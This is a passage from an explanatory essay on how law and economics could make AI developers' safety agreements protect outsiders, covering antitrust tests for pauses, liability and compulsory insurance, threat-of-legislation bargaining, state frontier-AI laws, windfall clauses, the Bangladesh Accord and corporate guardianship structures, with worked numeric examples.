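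A pause could raise prices even without a cartel, because customers would have fewer new models to choose from. But it could also free computing power for customers, as the common rule does in Gan's model. If developers slowed their research and used the spare computers to offer cheaper service, that would be evidence against a cartel. Regulators should ask for an explanation if developers left those computers idle while prices rose.

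The last question is the hardest because it requires estimating what companies would earn without the danger. In the original example, the danger is each developer's only selfish reason to agree. A company's own forecasts could show whether the same is true of a real agreement.

Nobody has published terms for the alleged slowdown of September 2026, so most of these tests can't yet be applied to it. A court that used the per se rule wouldn't apply them. The Justice Department could apply the tests before issuing a business review letter, and Congress could make them conditions of an exemption for pauses.

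## How could people outside the agreement get a claim on it?

In the two-developer example, A and B settle for restraint, which carries a 2% risk, because other people would bear nearly all of the loss. They would reduce the risk further out of self-interest if they had to bear enough of that loss themselves.

### Making developers pay after a catastrophe

If A and B stop until their systems pass safety tests, their combined expected profit falls by 8.28 and the chance of a catastrophe falls by 1.9 percentage points. They would prefer to stop if they expected to owe the victims of a catastrophe at least 8.28/0.019, or about 436. Non-parties would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, so making the developers liable for about 4.4% of that loss would be enough.

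Liability could replace an agreement to restrain. In the earlier assurance game, a developer that counts a catastrophe as an extra loss of more than 280 restrains itself whatever its rival does. Damages of more than 280 would have the same effect as concern for the victims, provided that each developer had to pay that much after any catastrophe.

But developers would have to pay after the catastrophe had already wiped out their profits. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses injurers who cannot pay everything they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, because she loses all she has either way. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

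Suppose A and B together hold assets of 200 that would survive a catastrophe. Stopping lowers their expected payment to victims by 1.9% of 200, or 3.8, which is less than the 8.28 in profit they would lose. So they don't stop, whether the court would order them to pay 200 or 10,000. A high share price doesn't help, since investors would probably sell the shares as soon as the catastrophe happened.

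The legal rule also affects how much care a developer takes. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that negligence gives an injurer with few assets a stronger incentive to take care, because taking proper care removes all its liability. For example, if a required precaution cuts the risk from 2% to 1.5%, it reduces the expected liability of a developer with assets of 200 by 1 under strict liability and by 4 under negligence.

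However, under negligence, a careful developer does not pay for harm that happens despite its care, so it may do too much of a risky activity. This matters for pacing because a court could ask whether a developer tested its model properly, but would be less likely to ask whether it should have been building models so quickly.

Liability works better for disasters that don't reduce the developers' profits. In the earlier version with this kind of catastrophe, A and B earn 100 together by racing and 90 by restraining. A bill of about 56 would make them prefer restraint, and they could pay it from one year's profits. Getting them to stop for tests would take a bill of about 526, which is more than they earn in five years.

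Victims would still have to prove their case. A hospital that lost its records to hijacked AI systems might struggle to show whose model was responsible. People harmed by a gradual loss of human control might be unable to point to any one decision that caused it. People not yet born cannot sue today, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Making developers pay in advance

Insurance gets around the problem of developers being unable to pay claims, because they pay for it while they still have money. Suppose the law requires A and B to buy cover of 500 between them, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

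| What both developers do | Yearly premium | Combined expected profit after the premium |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | −20 |
| Restrain | 10 | 78.2 |
| Stop until tests are passed | 0.5 | 79.42 |

Stopping now earns them the most. They feel the danger every year as a higher premium, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

Developers would have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses she would never have to pay herself. A law requiring insurance solves this only if the insurer can see how careful the developer is. If the insurer charged A and B a flat 10, they would go back to restraint, because stopping would no longer lower their premium. Shavell finds that compulsory cover can even make injurers less careful when insurers can't observe their care, because the insurer then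 pays for losses that would otherwise have come out of the injurer's own assets.

The government could instead require developers to hold enough assets to pay for a catastrophe. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can shut out firms whose activities are worth allowing. If A and B stop for tests, they impose an expected loss of 10 a year on non-parties and could easily pay that from profits of about 80. A rule requiring them to own 10,000 would still put them out of business.

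Shavell's earlier article also considers extending liability to whoever controls the injurer, such as a parent company. This would help if the parent had assets that survived the catastrophe and could make its subsidiary take more care. He adds that criminal penalties could deter people who have no more assets to lose, although imprisoning them has social costs.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers more than offset the carelessness that being insured encourages. They can do this by inspecting companies, adjusting premiums, refusing cover or paying for safety research. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because those people, like the nurse whose hospital never bought the model, can't protect themselves by avoiding a product they consider unsafe.

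The compulsory insurance he favours would therefore cover only catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns, because the developer would still bear the loss. He wants a single insurer partly because competing insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers.

Even good insurance has limits. Cover of 500 is enough to change what A and B do, but it would pay victims only 5% of what they lost. A further precaution that cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% would be worth taking for society, but the developers would take it only if they had cover of about 6,600, which an insurer might not be able to pay. Insurers also know little about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so an insurer could underestimate the danger and charge a developer too little.

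### The threat of a law

A government can also get companies to promise more by threatening to pass a law. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model this as a bargain between a regulator and a polluter. If they fail to agree, the legislature might pass a law. The polluter will accept any agreement that costs less than it expects the law to cost, and the regulator will accept any agreement that does at least as much good as it expects from the law.

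Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer chooses a level of precaution, a. Each unit spares the public a loss of 10, and the precautions together cost the developer a²/2. The best level for society is 10, where the public gains 100 and the developer spends 50. A law would require that level and add 10 in paperwork, so it would cost the developer 60 and leave society 40 better off.

If there is a 50% chance of a law, the developer expects the law to cost it 30. The developer will therefore agree to any level of precaution up to about 7.7, where its precautions would also cost 30. The government expects a net gain of 20 from waiting for the law, and a voluntary level of about 2.3 would achieve the same gain.

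| Chance of a law if talks fail | Lowest level the government accepts | Highest level the developer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10.4 |

Bargaining power determines where in this range the level of protection falls. A government that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer gets the highest level the developer accepts, or 10 if the developer would accept more. A developer in the same position gets the lowest level in the range. A stronger threat raises both ends of the range. This is why *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) finds that if a law is likely enough, the best level of protection is possible but not guaranteed.

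Non-parties can lose from such a bargain even when the government considers itself no worse off. With a 50% chance of a law, the public can expect a gain of 50 if talks fail, but only 22.5 from an agreement at the lowest level acceptable to the government. The government would accept that level because it also counts the developer's savings. People outside the agreement may therefore be better off without it if the developer has most of the bargaining power.

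Lobbying weakens the threat further. Glachant (2004) models a legislature influenced by the polluter's lobbying and an agreement that the regulator can't fully enforce. In his model, a voluntary agreement never reaches the social optimum, but it sometimes does better than the law the same legislature would pass.

Evidence from pollution control mostly supports the view that threats matter. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises a study in which voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions but the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Segerson (2018), reviewing this literature, notes that several scholars expect voluntary programmes to work best when backed by a strong threat. The nuclear operators faced such a threat and the chemical companies in Responsible Care did not, though comparing two industries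 can't establish that threats matter.

### Who gives way when the threat hangs over everyone?

A law on frontier AI would apply to every leading developer, so each might rely on the others to do enough to prevent it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) studies this problem with an emissions tax. In its simplest example, two identical firms each emit 10 units and earn 100. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 and will impose a tax of 4 a unit unless the firms reach that level voluntarily. The table lists Firm 1's profit first.

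| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 doesn't | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If neither firm takes part, each pays the tax and earns 64. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 does better to make the whole cut itself, which earns it 84. So one firm cuts its emissions by 4 while the other does nothing, and the regulator still meets its target.

Under the same formulas, with ten such firms and a target of 80, four firms take part and each earns 75. If one of them left, the other three would have to cut so much that they would prefer to pay the tax, and the agreement would collapse. But no firm can meet the target of 80 alone, so having no firms take part is also an equilibrium.

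Free-riding therefore doesn't stop the regulator from reaching its target in this model, but it makes the target more expensive to reach. A firm's costs rise steeply as it cuts more, so the cheapest solution is for all ten to cut equally. That would cost 40 in total, compared with 100 when four make all the cuts. The industry still prefers the voluntary agreement because it avoids the tax.

A factory can offset another's pollution by cutting its own emissions further, but a careful AI developer can't make a reckless rival's model safe. Suppose ten developers each add one percentage point to the yearly risk and the government wants a total of 1%. If three stay out of the agreement, they alone add about 3%, so the other seven can't meet the target even by eliminating the risk from their own systems. The government should therefore threaten to penalise developers that stay out, even when the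 rest have made progress.

The threat must also be believable. As of December 2026, the federal threat to American developers looks fairly weak, because the White House Accord only raises the possibility of a law. Some states have been more willing to act.

### Giving promises legal force

American law already holds developers to some of what they say in public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, so the FTC can act against a company that misleads its customers about something that matters to their choices. A developer that advertised a safety test it had never run would be an obvious candidate for enforcement.

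The FTC can rarely fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

This law protects customers, so it helps non-parties only when they want the same thing customers do. The nurse can complain to the FTC but can't sue under Section 5 herself. A company can also avoid deception by openly weakening its promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy on pausing. Strict enforcement might discourage specific promises, since vague ones are harder to call deceptive.

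California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) deals with that last problem by making the promise compulsory. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against employees who disclose a catastrophic danger.

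Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties when a developer breaks its framework, and they can't exceed $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. The developer still writes its own framework, and can lower its safeguards by publishing a new version and explaining why. The law doesn't require an independent audit, although a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors.

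New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is untested. Its requirements are similar to California's, and it allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also gives the state an office to oversee developers. As in California, members of the public can't sue a developer for breaking its own framework. Neither law sets a maximum speed. Trump has pressed Congress to override state laws on AI.

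Developers could give outsiders stronger rights by contract. American courts sometimes let a person who didn't sign a contract enforce it, if the parties intended to give her that right. The general public probably couldn't enforce a contract that left this unclear, because courts distinguish people a contract is meant to benefit from people who merely happen to gain. The developers could also rule out such lawsuits in the contract.

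Under a proposed contract called a windfall clause, developers would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes, which would give outsiders a share of the gains. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack add this promise to the Oxford model, in which teams cut safety to win a race. Because the winner keeps less, the gap between winning and losing shrinks, and teams take fewer risks to win. The clause takes effect only if every team signs.

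The earlier example gave a 42% chance of disaster with two teams that know each other's capability. By Bova and colleagues' formulas, a pledge to donate half the winnings lowers that chance to 23% if each team values donated money as much as its own, and to 28% if it values donated money 60% as much. The pledge works only for developers that already care where the money goes. If teams place no value on the donations, the risk stays at 42% and the winner still gives up half its prize.

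A windfall clause would also pay nothing after a disaster that left no profits to share. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to collect.

### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered people back to work. Within weeks, clothing brands that bought from Bangladeshi factories began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two international union federations and several Bangladeshi unions.

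The unions had as many seats as the brands on the committee that ran the Accord, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, provided a neutral chair. Independent engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and published what they found. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs.

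If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and then ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands. Both settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. Factory workers could therefore, through their unions, make a foreign company pay for precautions it had promised but not delivered.

Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It also inspected factories and required repairs, but unions were not parties to it and had no comparable right to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs, while the Accord was reporting about 90%.

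These figures suggest that companies can do a lot without giving outsiders a right to sue. But the Alliance operated alongside the Accord, and journalists and campaigners would have noticed if its factories had fallen far behind. Each programme also calculated its own repair rate, so a small difference between them means little. The unions' rights probably mattered most when a brand would otherwise have refused to pay.

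An AI agreement could copy this arrangement. Hospital associations, consumer groups or unions could sign alongside the developers, receive the evaluators' reports and demand arbitration if a developer broke the agreed limits. They could also veto changes that would weaken the agreement. Their signatures would not exempt the developers from competition law, so a joint pause would still need legal protection.

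It is less clear why developers would sign. The brands faced public outrage over a disaster that had already happened, and no brand had to pay more than $500,000 a year towards running the Accord. In the two-developer example, outsiders' approval would have to be worth at least 8.28 to A and B before they agreed to stop. For real developers, several months of progress could bring billions of dollars in profits.

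The unions also had members who could tell them what was wrong in a factory, but hardly anyone outside an AI company knows what happens during a training run. The public has no single organisation to speak for it, and future generations have none at all.

### Who can speak for outsiders from within?

Some developers have tried to give the public a voice through their corporate structure. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public can't sue even if the company says it exists to benefit them.

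Both companies have also given power over their boards to people who are supposed to put the mission first. Several countries have similarly appointed an official to speak for future generations.

| Who speaks for outsiders | Who appoints them | What they can or could block |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | It can replace the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release |
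| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Its own trustees | Nothing directly, but it can elect most of the company's board |
| Future Generations Commissioner, Wales | Welsh ministers | Nothing, but public bodies must publish a reply to recommendations |
| Commissioner for Future Generations, Israel, 2001–2006 | The speaker of parliament | Could slow a bill by asking for time to comment |
| Commissioner for Future Generations, Hungary, 2008–2011 | Parliament | Could go to court over environmental damage |

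The two company bodies have real formal power. But most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be checking their own decisions. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The public does not vote on who represents it in either body.

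Formal power may also fail when somebody uses it. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive. Investors objected, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board may have been wrong to dismiss him. Even so, the episode suggests that directors who want to stop profitable work need support from employees and investors.

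The government officials were more independent of industry but depended on politicians. Israel appointed nobody to succeed its first commissioner, and Hungary merged its office into the general ombudsman's. The Welsh office, which can only make recommendations, has lasted longest. A government has an obvious motive to remove an official who delays its plans, though three cases don't prove that governments abolish guardians with stronger powers.

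None of these officials had authority over an AI company's training runs. A guardian could gain that authority by joining an agreement like the Bangladesh Accord as a party with the right to see evaluations and take a developer to arbitration. Somebody alive today would still have to choose the guardian and decide what future people would want, and future people could never dismiss a guardian who served them badly.

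### When is an agreement no longer voluntary?

A developer can voluntarily make a binding commitment. If it signs a contract like the Bangladesh Accord, it can't ignore an arbitrator's decision, but nobody forced it to sign. An agreement stops being voluntary when the law punishes a developer for refusing to join or for leaving.

Liability and compulsory insurance fall outside this definition because they leave developers free to agree or not, though they change what developers want to agree to. In the two-developer example, A and B choose to stop once the law requires them to carry insurance. If the government dropped the requirement, they would go back to a 2% risk.

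A threatened law is harder to classify. If legislation has a 20% chance of passing, the developer in the bargaining example accepts precautions that cost it up to 12, although it could still refuse and hope that no law passes. If the law is almost certain to pass, the developer is effectively choosing only how to comply. California's developers must already have a framework, but they can decide what it contains.

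If developers agree to more caution than suits them because they fear a law, and legislators then decide that no law is needed, the developers will have less reason to keep the part of the agreement that protects only other people. Legislators could avoid this by passing a law that takes effect automatically if an independent evaluator finds that the developers have broken their promises.

Compulsion would also remove the antitrust risk of a joint slowdown. But a government can protect non-parties only if it takes their losses into account. American legislators answer to American voters, and a law that satisfied those voters could still fail to protect people in other countries and people not yet born.
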